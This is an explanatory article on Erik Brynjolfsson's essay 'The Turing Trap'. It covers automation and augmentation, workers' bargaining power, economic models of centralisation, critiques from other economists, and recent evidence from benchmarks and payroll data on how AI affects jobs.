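# Erik Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" and the case for AI that augments workers

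## The essay and its setting at Stanford

Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford University who studies how digital technology changes productivity, wages and the way firms organise work. In the spring of 2022 he published *The Turing Trap* in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The essay argues that artificial intelligence (AI) that imitates people tends to replace them at work, and that workers who are no longer needed for production lose both income and the power to demand a share of the output (Brynjolfsson, 2022). He argued that AI that extends what people can do keeps them necessary and also creates far more wealth. He also thought that researchers, executives and governments have stronger incentives to automate than is good for society.

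The name comes from Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could imitate a human. Brynjolfsson's trap is a self-sustaining economic equilibrium in which a few people hold the wealth and power and everyone else lacks the means to change that. The phrase has remained in use, and Heck (2026) borrowed it for *The Turing Trap is turning into a Talent Trap*, a *Fortune* commentary on AI strategies that could strand millions of skilled workers.

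### Turing's game as a goal for engineers

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game for three players, to avoid arguing over the meaning of "machine" and "think". A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y, and must question them and work out from their typewritten answers which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the simpler version that Brynjolfsson uses, a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a human's.

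As a teenager, Brynjolfsson thought the Turing test was a good test, but he later changed his mind. He explained why in a public conversation with the economist Anton Korinek, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *The Turing Trap* (2022). He said that when a magician makes a woman float above the stage, nobody should conclude that the magician has solved gravity, because the trick may only show that people are easy to fool.

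Brynjolfsson objects to the imitation game as a target for engineers on economic grounds, which is separate from the complaint about it as a measure of intelligence. A machine that closely imitates a worker makes the worker unnecessary, which pushes wages down. Imitation also limits how much living standards can rise. He imagines that 3,500 years ago Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had a team of brilliant engineers and automated every job in Greece, from herding sheep and making pots to chanting over the sick. Output per hour of labour would soar and the Greeks would have a life of leisure. They would still live far worse than people do now, because most of the value that economies have added since then lies in goods and services that no ancient king could buy.

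The thought experiment is a good one, but it assumes no new inventions. It shows that cheap pots alone would never have produced modern medicine, but not that automating the potters' work would have hindered it. Greeks freed from work might well have taken up research.

Brynjolfsson also believed that imitating humans is often the harder engineering problem. The roboticist Hans Moravec had observed in 1988 that computers reach adult level at checkers far more easily than they acquire a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Brynjolfsson went further, arguing that in many domains engineers will find it easier to build a machine that does something no human can do than one that matches ordinary people at everyday tasks. On this view, a machine that comforts a baby or picks the ripest blueberry from a bush is harder to build than one that etches millions of transistors on a sliver of silicon.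 This claim has held up less well since 2022 than the rest of his argument. Conversation is one of the most ordinary human skills, and large language models have now made it possible for machines to pass Turing's test, as Gonçalves (2025) pointed out in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*.

### What the terms mean

Human-like AI, or HLAI, is Brynjolfsson's term for AI designed to match human abilities, such as software that takes dictation as a typist would. He avoids the more common phrase "human-level AI" because it suggests that intelligence is a single scale, perhaps with humans at the top. But a pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies better than any person, and chimpanzees have better short-term memory than humans. He also distinguishes HLAI from "artificial general intelligence" because that phrase, taken literally, would cover every problem that any human, animal or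 machine can solve, and such a system would not be much like a human.

Automation means using a machine to do a task that a person already does. His example is a bookshop that swaps its human cashiers for robot cashiers and changes nothing else. Augmentation means using a machine to let people do what they could not do before, so that their labour stays necessary. Here the example is a bulldozer, with which one driver can move earth that nobody could shift with a shovel. (Growth theorists use "labour-augmenting" in a different, technical sense.)

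Economists also call a machine a substitute for labour if it lowers the value of a worker's contribution, and a complement if it raises that value. A robot cashier is a substitute because a shop that has one will pay less for a human at the till. A bulldozer is a complement because a builder will pay much more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a spade.

"The Turing Trap" associates automation with substituting for workers and augmentation with complementing them, but one machine can do both. A bulldozer, for example, makes its driver more valuable and reduces demand for workers with shovels. When Korinek pressed him about tractors, Brynjolfsson agreed that the same machine can be a substitute at one level of a system and a complement at another. He took this as a reason to prefer broad measures, such as taxes and new benchmarks for AI research, to lists of good and bad inventions.

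Brynjolfsson does not oppose automation. He notes in the essay that dull, dirty and dangerous tasks are often the first that machines take over, and he told Korinek that he would love to see much more of that. He also said he would be glad if technology advanced faster, but he thinks skills, organisations and institutions are not adapting quickly enough to keep up. In his view, too much effort goes into replacing people and too little into equipping them.

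### Where the idea came from

Brynjolfsson had long worked on the contrast between technology that replaces workers and technology that augments them. In the 1980s he co-founded a company that built expert systems, an early kind of AI, and then wrote a doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on information technology and the reorganisation of work. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), he and the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee distinguished technologies that people race against, where one side or the other wins, from technologies that people race with. The same theme runs through their better-known book, *The Second Machine Age* (2014). He has said the idea became clearer when he read the literature on substitutes and complements more closely.

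Brynjolfsson also drew on computer science. In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson wrote that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. Nilsson called the pursuit of such machines "strong AI" and the attempt to build machines that help humans "weak AI". The philosopher John Searle had coined both terms in 1980 to distinguish a computer that really is a mind from one that is a powerful tool. Brynjolfsson suspects that using them as names for research goals did some harm, because many of the ablest people naturally chose "strong" over "weak". He offers no evidence for this beyond the words themselves, but it is why he uses "automation" and "augmentation" instead.

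Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, make a similar diagnosis with four more years of evidence. Gabriel Unger is an economist at Brynjolfsson's research centre, and Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist. They attribute the bias towards automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. They trace the view that AI should augment workers to an older tradition within the field, the study of human-computer interaction. They still call this view a minority position, though they report that a small but growing number of businesses are beginning to accept it.

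### The Digital Economy Lab and HAI

Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a research centre he left MIT to lead in 2020. The Lab became part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that July, as The Stanford Daily reported in *Digital Economy Lab to join Stanford HAI Institute* (2020). Its stated purpose is close to the essay's, that people should become "more empowered, not displaced" as machines become more capable.

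Stanford HAI, which opened in March 2019, had adopted the same position before Brynjolfsson arrived. Its founding principles included the aim that AI should augment human capabilities and not replace humans. Its current *About* page bases three principles on the institute's initials: AI should be guided by its human impact, designed to augment people, and inspired by human intelligence. The essay and its host institution therefore share a commitment, but HAI's statements add no independent support to the economics. In an older statement, HAI encourages individual researchers to defend particular policies while the institute itself stays neutral, so the essay's tax proposals are Brynjolfsson's own.

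On 15 November 2022 the institute held a conference called "AI in the Loop: Humans in Charge". The title reverses the phrase "human in the loop", which engineers use when a largely automatic system occasionally asks a person for confirmation. The organisers wanted the person to run things and the AI to assist. In Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022), an interview before the event, the bioengineer Russ Altman said that human control should be the default and autonomous systems a rare exception. He expected the speakers to disagree about whether engineers could make AI "human-centred" by following a set of design principles or would have to judge case by case.

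Brynjolfsson mentioned the slogan to Korinek with approval, but it covers only part of his concern. Altman was talking about who makes the decision, while Brynjolfsson is mostly concerned with which people production needs and therefore pays. A company could keep one person firmly in charge of a system that has taken over the work of twenty.

When a member of the Brookings audience asked for good examples of augmentation, one of Brynjolfsson's examples was the work of his colleague Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who became HAI's founding director. She was working on robots that help older people with household tasks so that they can keep managing their own homes. Such robots augment the older person in Brynjolfsson's sense, but they might replace a paid home help. Later in the same conversation, he listed care of the elderly among the jobs that only humans could do.

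Brynjolfsson also has a commercial interest in AI. AI Fund, an investor in Workhelix, lists him as the company's co-founder and co-chairman, together with McAfee. Workhelix divides a client's jobs into tasks and scores each task for its suitability for AI, according to a press summary from MIT News, so he gains when large firms adopt AI. In 2022 he presented the company as a case of augmentation, describing software that picks out promising résumés for hiring managers. It is hard to tell whether his stake would bias him towards automation or against it, since a manager can use a list of suitable tasks to equip staff or to cut them. The Lab takes money from foundations, individual donors and companies, including the payroll processor ADP, with which it also does research on the labour market.

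### Is Turing to blame?

Bernardo Gonçalves, a researcher at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, thinks that Turing has been portrayed unfairly, and cites the Turing Trap as an example. He reads the imitation game in Turing's 1950 paper as a thought experiment about what digital computers could do, not a target for product engineers. Turing wanted a machine that had learned from experience. In a 1951 lecture he said that arranging a machine's lessons to build in the intended result would be "a gross form of cheating". Turing had been content with chess, but he turned to conversation as a concession to two critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, who had dismissed chess as mere rule-following.

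Gonçalves attributes the change in meaning to Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1966 presented his simple scripted chatbot, ELIZA, as a striking form of Turing's test. From the early 1990s, the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, rewarded similar programs and established the idea of the test as a contest in fooling people.

If Gonçalves is right about all of this, very little of the economic argument changes. The argument is mainly that what machines can do affects how much employers need workers, which affects what workers can ask for, and none of this depends on Turing. Turing matters only where Brynjolfsson explains why technologists find human abilities such an attractive target and proposes replacing the test with other benchmarks. That part depends on what later researchers learned from Turing's paper, and here Gonçalves's own history somewhat supports Brynjolfsson. John McCarthy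 and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI, never meant to run the test, but they followed Turing in defining their problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, which still makes humans the standard.

Gonçalves also has more serious objections that do not depend on Turing. He would rather question an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation than a paper from 1950, and he finds the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and poorly tested. He observes that one could say a nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented its operator, but only by overlooking the several other workers whose livelihoods it took. He also challenges Brynjolfsson's main example, in which robot cashiers are the unimaginative way to improve a bookshop and Amazon is the imaginative one, with its vast selection, reviews and round-the-clock service.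 Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether the machines in its warehouses augment the people or the people augment the machines. Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that the line between complements and substitutes is clearer in theory than in practice. That concession does not answer the objection to the Amazon example, because Amazon chiefly augments its customers, and a wider choice of books does not give warehouse workers any bargaining power.

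## How replaceable workers could lose income and political power

Brynjolfsson argues that being hard to replace would help Amazon's warehouse workers ask for a pay rise. He uses "bargaining power" to mean workers' ability to claim a share of output because production would suffer without them. His argument begins with wages, but its more distinctive part is about who holds the knowledge that production needs.

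### From wages to politics

A firm will pay a worker at most what it would lose if the worker left. A machine that can do the same task lowers that amount, and more of the income goes to whoever owns or designed the machine. Brynjolfsson stresses that technology has usually made workers more valuable instead. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and jet engines made flying so attractive that airlines employed more pilots. But the real wages of Americans with only a high school education fell over the forty years before he wrote, and he considers changes in technology the biggest cause.

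Newer evidence comes from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. In the work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. This is consistent with clients beginning to see freelancers as interchangeable. But some freelancers have gained. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, though both companies have an interest in that result.

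The next link in the argument is knowledge. Historically, most economically useful knowledge was in people's heads, and no single head could hold enough to run even a medium-sized business. Owners had to spread decisions among many people, who gained some power as a result. Such knowledge is inalienable: its holder cannot pass all of it on, and the law does not let an employer own it. An experienced buyer can resign and take her sense of the market with her. Once the same knowledge is in a database or a trained model, a company can own it, copy it and sell it. (Brynjolfsson's lab later used this distinction between tacit and codified knowledge to interpret payroll data on young workers.)

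Brynjolfsson explains why knowledge gives people power using the theory of incomplete contracts, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out in 1986 and Hart and John Moore extended in 1990. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so people must renegotiate when something unforeseen happens. Anyone who controls an asset the others need does well in that bargaining because they can threaten to withhold it. Brynjolfsson counts useful knowledge as such an asset. A worker who has it can demand higher pay and a voice in decisions, but loses both when the employer can get the knowledge elsewhere.

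The last step, from economic to political concentration, is the least developed part of the essay. Brynjolfsson mainly offers a remark attributed to the American judge Louis Brandeis, that a country can have democracy or concentrated wealth but not both. Brynjolfsson and the economist Zoë Hitzig (2025) later supplied some mechanisms in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They point out that large firms can afford more lobbying, and that firms whose AI systems search, summarise and select information gain influence over public debate. They also suggest that people may invest less in education if it no longer pays, which could weaken civic life, but they call this an open empirical question.

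### Why he does not rely on redistribution

Brynjolfsson argues that people replaced by machines could not defend their share of the economy's output. He accepts that a fully automated economy could, in principle, share its output widely, for example if a government taxed the machines' owners to support everyone else. But unlike workers, who can strike or move to another employer, people living on these payments would have nothing to withhold if the payments stopped.

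Brynjolfsson compares the risk to replaceable workers with what happened under free trade. Economists proposed to maximise trade and then compensate the workers and regions that lost from it. As the winners gained power, they abandoned the plan to compensate the losers, and the resulting backlash helped bring in tariffs.

The comparison supports his claim that promised compensation may never arrive. It is weaker support for the idea of a trap in which the losers can do nothing, because these losers had enough political power to help reverse the policy. Retired people also complicate the argument. They cannot strike, but their votes make it hard for governments to cut their pensions. Brynjolfsson's argument depends on votes counting for less as wealth concentrates. He and Hitzig cite research finding that US policy followed the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely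 than those of average citizens. That is evidence of unequal influence, but it falls well short of showing that the majority is powerless.

### The wholesaler and the retailer

*The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) uses a small model to quantify the loss of bargaining power. A wholesaler puts effort L_W into the quality of its products, and a retailer puts effort L_R into understanding local customers. The shop's revenue is √(L_W × L_R). The two firms cannot write effort into a contract, and each holds information that the other needs, so they split the revenue equally. Each firm's payoff is its share of the revenue minus half the square of its effort.

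Each then chooses an effort of 1/4, which maximises half the revenue minus their own cost. Both hold back a little because each bears the full cost of extra effort but gets only half the revenue it brings in.

Now suppose that sensors and predictive software give the wholesaler everything the retailer knows about local demand. The wholesaler no longer has to share the revenue with her and can hire her for a payment that just covers the cost of her effort. Because it keeps the rest of the revenue, it chooses the most efficient level of effort for both of them, which is 1/2.

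| | Retailer holds the local knowledge | Wholesaler has it too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort by each | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total revenue | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Payment to retailer | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Cost of retailer's effort | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| Retailer's surplus | 3/32 | 0 |
| Wholesaler's surplus | 3/32 | 1/4 |
| Total surplus | 3/16 | 1/4 |

The retailer's pay stays the same, but she works twice as hard for it, so a study of earnings alone would miss her loss. She also still has a job, and no machine has taken over her work. She has lost her whole surplus only because the wholesaler no longer depends on what she knows.

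The wholesaler gains 5/32 and the retailer loses 3/32, so the wholesaler could compensate her in full and still gain 1/16. Nothing in the model makes it do so, which illustrates Brynjolfsson's worry about redistribution. The fall to zero depends on the assumption that the wholesaler can hire her at cost. If a rival wholesaler also wanted to hire her, she would keep something.

### Will AI centralise decisions?

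Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the idea to whole organisations. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning could not work because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who know their local circumstances. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as café managers in a franchise. The three agree who will own the assets, invest effort that no contract can specify, and then divide the proceeds according to what each contributes to the possible coalitions among them.

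If only the manager can know her neighbourhood's tastes, it is better in the model for her to own the shop and its ovens. When she owns them, learning those tastes also raises what she could earn alone if talks with the franchiser broke down, so she puts in more effort.

AI can change this in two ways. First, it can codify local knowledge, so that headquarters can own it along with the ovens. Whether central ownership is more efficient then depends on how much the cafés gain from coordination. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction raises the value of extra effort, and let α be the share of that value, before any gain from coordination, that a manager could achieve without headquarters. Central ownership is more efficient whenever λ > 1 + 3α. For a manager who could achieve half the value alone, λ would have to exceed 2.5.

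The second way is by increasing how much information headquarters can process. With N similar cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of K, the condition for centralisation to be worthwhile becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With a hundred cafés and α again at one half, λ must exceed about 15 to meet this condition if headquarters can follow only ten cafés, but only about 1.5 if it can follow all of them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation may be worthwhile even at a lower λ.

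Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict from this that firms will get larger, industries will become more concentrated and local managers will have less autonomy. They find early signs of all three, mostly in retail. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain ran a system at headquarters that set when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one stocked. The share of US retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017. Firms that invested heavily in information technology also grew, much more in sales than in headcount.

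This evidence is suggestive, but nearly all of it concerns older computing, and mergers and private equity buyouts also made retailers larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They also expect some decisions to stay local, because some knowledge is hard to codify, signals take time to travel, and laws or public preferences may require a human to be present.

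In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that the same technology could instead decentralize power. Tacit knowledge is often held at headquarters. For example, a franchiser knows about marketing and supply chains, while the local manager may mostly follow a manual. If AI makes the franchiser's knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. He expects wide access to AI, noting that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024, but he says this depends on competition between AI developers and on regulation that permits open models.

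Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledged that knowledge could move outwards, but they expected control to centralise where local units depend heavily on one another. Neither side has conclusive evidence. Goldfarb's case is more persuasive for small businesses than for employees. A café owner who can do without a franchiser becomes more independent, but her staff do so only if they can leave and open their own cafés. Both sides also cite Sam Altman's prediction of a one-person, billion-dollar company, one as an example of centralisation and the other as an example of decentralisation. On either reading, workers would have no bargaining power with such a company because it would need almost no workers.

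### Korinek's two objections

In their Brookings conversation, Anton Korinek asked whether the trap could be avoided. When a production process has several complementary steps, automating some of them makes the remaining human steps more valuable, but automating all of them leaves nothing for people to do. Technology in a given industry may therefore help workers at first and replace them later. Korinek suggested that because the abilities of the human brain are finite, the trap may be unavoidable in the long run unless progress stops.

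Brynjolfsson replied that a tractor still needs a driver, at least for a while, and that another part of the chain may become valuable after that. But he accepted the long-run point. He expected people to remain indispensable for "a few decades", after which society would need institutions to protect their political and bargaining power when they no longer were. He did not think this was the challenge of 2022 "or even 2030". Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told him that machines might do most of what humans can by 2029, but Brynjolfsson guessed it would take somewhat longer.

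Korinek also asked whether society should free people from labour instead of augmenting it. Economic models treat work as a burden, and paid labour has been the main source of income for only about 250 years. He thought people might flourish more without having to work, and worried that economists were too attached to the present system.

Brynjolfsson answered that many people find meaning in work. He pointed out that places where disability and welfare payments had replaced jobs have some of the highest rates of suicide and deaths from drugs and alcohol. Those places are a poor test of Korinek's proposal, because people there had lost good incomes and received meagre support. Brynjolfsson was content for people to find fulfilment outside paid work, but his main concern was still that they would depend on the generosity of whoever held power.

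Brynjolfsson conceded more here than it seems. Redistribution can be made secure after all if institutions can one day protect people whose labor is no longer needed, but if they can't, augmentation only postpones the trap. Either way, much depends on how long people stay indispensable.

### How long is "a few decades"?

The essay's main evidence that machines will not soon take over whole jobs is a study of 950 occupations, in which Brynjolfsson reported that machine learning could do all the tasks of none. The paper he cites is slightly more cautious. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, counted 964 occupations and concluded that "few (if any)" jobs could be fully automated. The figure of 950 appears in a related paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Tambe (2019), *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market?*

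For the 2018 paper, online crowdworkers rated 2,069 work activities against 23 statements about their suitability for machine learning. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, and massage therapists lowest. The researchers did not try to automate any of the activities. The ratings were based on machine learning as it then stood, and the researchers warned that the method would need updating. The study is good evidence that jobs mix very different tasks, but weak evidence about how long machines will be unable to do the harder ones.

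Three years after the Brookings conversation, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, mostly from workers on Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave AI agents the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

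By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That November, Anthropic released a stronger model (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), which scored 41.3% according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Better models were only part of the reason for the rise. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) noted in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that in July a second agent criticised the first one's work and sent it back for correction, and the leading model could spend up to $150 per project. A client would hardly care where the improvement came from, and $150 is still less than the median professional charged.

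A job involves more than completing projects, however. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or being physically present. The freelancers also supplied complete briefs, although finding out what a client wants can be a large part of the job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular tasks of staff at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research, and the best models received an average score of 65%. Hong (2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

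So the 2018 finding may still hold for most occupations, but it gives workers less protection than Brynjolfsson suggests. The retailer in his own example lost her entire surplus while still doing her job. A client who can get a machine to do two in five projects acceptably needs fewer freelancers and can push the rest to accept lower pay, even if no freelancer's occupation disappears. "A few decades" now looks much too long for work that can be assigned in a written brief and delivered as a file. The index provides no evidence on whether machines can do childcare, deliveries and most of the other jobs that Brynjolfsson told Korinek only humans could do.

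## Whether automating a task hurts workers

When a project takes a freelancer fewer hours, clients may still hire as many freelancers as before, because cheaper projects can lead them to order more. Brynjolfsson told Korinek that six factors decide whether a technology raises or lowers wages, citing an article he wrote in *Science* with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The first two are substitution and complementarity, and the other four depend on how buyers, workers and firms respond.

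Price elasticity measures how much more people buy when a price falls. If a jet engine lets each pilot carry passengers twice as far in an hour, airlines need more pilots only if people fly more than twice as much. People did, so the number of pilots grew. If they had bought hardly any more flights, as they buy hardly any more salt when it gets cheaper, the same engine would have cut the number of pilots needed by about half.

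Income elasticity is how much people's spending on something changes as their income rises. People who grow richer spend more on some things, such as restaurant meals, and less on others, so new work can appear far from the industry that changed. The elasticity of labour supply is how many more hours people offer when pay rises. If many people will work for slightly higher pay, extra demand for labour mostly creates jobs, and if few will, it mostly raises pay. Finally, firms can redesign how they work, which can change the other five factors.

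Engineers can decide what a machine does, but they can't control how much demand grows when prices fall, such as how much more people fly when fares drop. Brynjolfsson's conclusion that society can largely choose technologies that raise wages is therefore only partly true. Radiology shows how hard it is to predict what automation will do to jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and there are still too few radiologists. An ageing population is part of the reason. Radiologists also do work besides reading scans, such as comparing what they see with the patient's history, deciding how urgent it is and signing the report.

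### The Turing Transformation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, made the main reply to Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). They argued that whether a machine automates a task matters less than whose task it automates. If AI takes over a scarce and well-paid skill, many people who lack that skill can do the rest of the job. They call this a Turing Transformation.

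Their model adapts one by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Each unit of output requires one unit of task 1 and one unit of task 2. Every worker has two hours and can do a unit of task 2 in an hour. Only skilled workers can do task 1 that fast, and the others are so slow at it that no firm would hire them for it. Anyone can earn a wage w per hour in self-employment.

Suppose w is 0.2 and there are three workers, one of them skilled. Without AI, the skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces 1. Her pay is between 0.4, which she could earn on her own, and 1, the whole output. The other two workers earn 0.4 each outside the sector.

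Now suppose that AI can do task 1 at a cost c of 0.3 per unit. All three workers can spend both their hours on task 2. Dividing the job between a person and a machine has its own cost, and the model assumes that it reduces output by a share β, here 0.4. Each worker then produces 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. The AI costs 0.36 of that, which leaves 0.84 per worker, or 0.42 an hour. With α standing for the number of workers, total pay in the sector is

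2α(1 − β)(1 − c) = 2 × 3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 2.52.

Total pay in the sector was previously between 0.4 and 1. Some of the increase comes from the two unskilled workers moving in from jobs elsewhere, where they earned 0.8 between them. The combined income of all three workers still rises, from at most 1.8 to 2.52. The unskilled workers more than double their pay, but the skilled worker loses if she used to earn more than 0.84.

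The result depends on there being other people who could do the work with the AI's help. If the skilled worker is the only one, as in Acemoglu's version, α is 1 and the AI would leave just 0.84 to pay her, less than the 1 she could have earned without it. Adopting the AI would reduce total output net of costs, so the firm and the worker would do better to agree not to use it. But the AI could lower her pay even if no one used it. A firm that bought the AI and paid her the self-employment rate of 0.4 would keep 0.44, so it would not agree to pay her more than 0.56 for doing both tasks herself. Agrawal and colleagues accept that a Turing Trap can arise under these conditions.

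The happier case also depends on workers capturing the gain. They do in the model because firms compete for a limited number of workers and buy the AI at a fixed price. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of AI might have enough market power to take the gain themselves. In the example, an owner without rivals could raise the price of the AI from 0.3 to about 0.67 before firms stopped using it with unskilled workers. At that price, those workers would again earn 0.2 an hour.

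The reply is therefore much stronger on wages than on bargaining power. Bargaining is central to Brynjolfsson's argument, but Agrawal and colleagues chose not to model it because they thought it would add complication and little insight. After the transformation, any of the three workers can replace any other, and they are well paid only because firms want more workers than there are.

Their best-known example is London taxi drivers, who study for three or four years to pass a test on the city's streets, known as the Knowledge. Digital maps now let anyone with a phone navigate the city as well as they can. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but many more people can now do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people drive for Uber alone. But a headcount does not show how many hours these people drive or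 what they earn. And a driver whom Uber can replace with almost anyone who owns a car has little bargaining power.

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that augmentation can increase inequality. Personal computers came out of a research tradition that aimed to extend human abilities, and they mostly do things that people cannot. Educated workers found the most valuable uses for them, bookkeepers and clerks lost routine work, and the pay gap widened.

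This example is less convincing. The clerks lost out because computers took over their tasks, which Brynjolfsson would call automation. Agrawal and colleagues concede that many people call it that and that technologies are hard to classify, which would be a problem for any law that relied on the distinction. The history of computers supports their claim that the label does not reliably predict who gains, but it does not show that augmentation hurt the clerks.

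A larger model reaches a similar conclusion about wages. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) used the careers of Americans in a long-running survey to estimate how pay depends on the match between workers' skills and their tasks. In their model, AI can augment a task, automate it or simplify it so that it requires less skill. With moderate progress in AI, average wages in the model rise by 28%, and the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24%. Simplification accounts for most of the fall in inequality, because it lets less skilled workers compete for jobs that were closed to them.

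The gain in average wages shrinks to 0.3% when Althoff and Reichardt add the costs of adopting AI, which are highest for less skilled workers, although the wage ratio still falls by 15%. They assume a perfectly competitive labour market in which workers receive exactly what they add to output, so we cannot learn from the model whether workers would lose bargaining power.

### An assistant in the call centre

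In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer, a large software company, introduced an AI assistant. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and that the gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months in the job did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months did without it. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents also seemed to learn from the suggestions, since during software outages they were still more productive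 than before they had the assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found that an assistant made agents faster, with little sign that they were putting in less effort.

Both sides claim this kind of software as an example. Brynjolfsson told Korinek that Cresta, which makes such software, was augmenting its users because customers still talk to a person, who gets useful advice. Agrawal and colleagues count the assistant in Brynjolfsson's own study as automation. In their model, the software does the skilled task, finding the right answer, while explaining it politely is the more common task.

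Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different workers. A novice can now solve problems she couldn't before. But the company can now supply part of an expert's skill to everyone, which weakens the bargaining position her knowledge gave her. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for the data used to train such systems.

The study cannot show which effect matters more for pay, because it has no data on wages or total demand for labour. If agents resolve 15% more problems per hour, the same number of problems takes about 13% fewer hours. As with the pilots, the effect on employment depends on whether cheaper support leads the company to provide more of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought that firms might hire more novices because they had become more productive, or might look for AI that could replace them.

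### Young workers on the payroll

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) later found, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, that fewer young people have jobs in some occupations, including customer support. They used records from the payroll processor ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The title refers to the birds that warned miners of gas, because the researchers suspect that young workers may feel the effects of AI first. They published the first version in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026.

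They divided occupations into five groups according to how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. (Earlier versions led with figures of 13% and 16%, which came from a different calculation.)

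The researchers found no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose by 4%. The gap found among young workers did not appear among experienced ones. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to distinguish AI use that replaces work from use that complements it. Anthropic matches conversations to the tasks of each occupation and classifies each one as "automative" if Claude substitutes for a person's work or "augmentative" if it complements that work. The researchers then ranked occupations by their share of each kind.

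Young people's employment fell in the occupations with the highest shares of automative AI use but not in those with the highest shares of augmentative use. When the researchers included both measures and overall usage in one calculation, a one-standard-deviation increase in automative use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among the youngest workers. Augmentative use had no clear relation to their employment, though it was associated with slightly faster growth among workers aged 41 and over.

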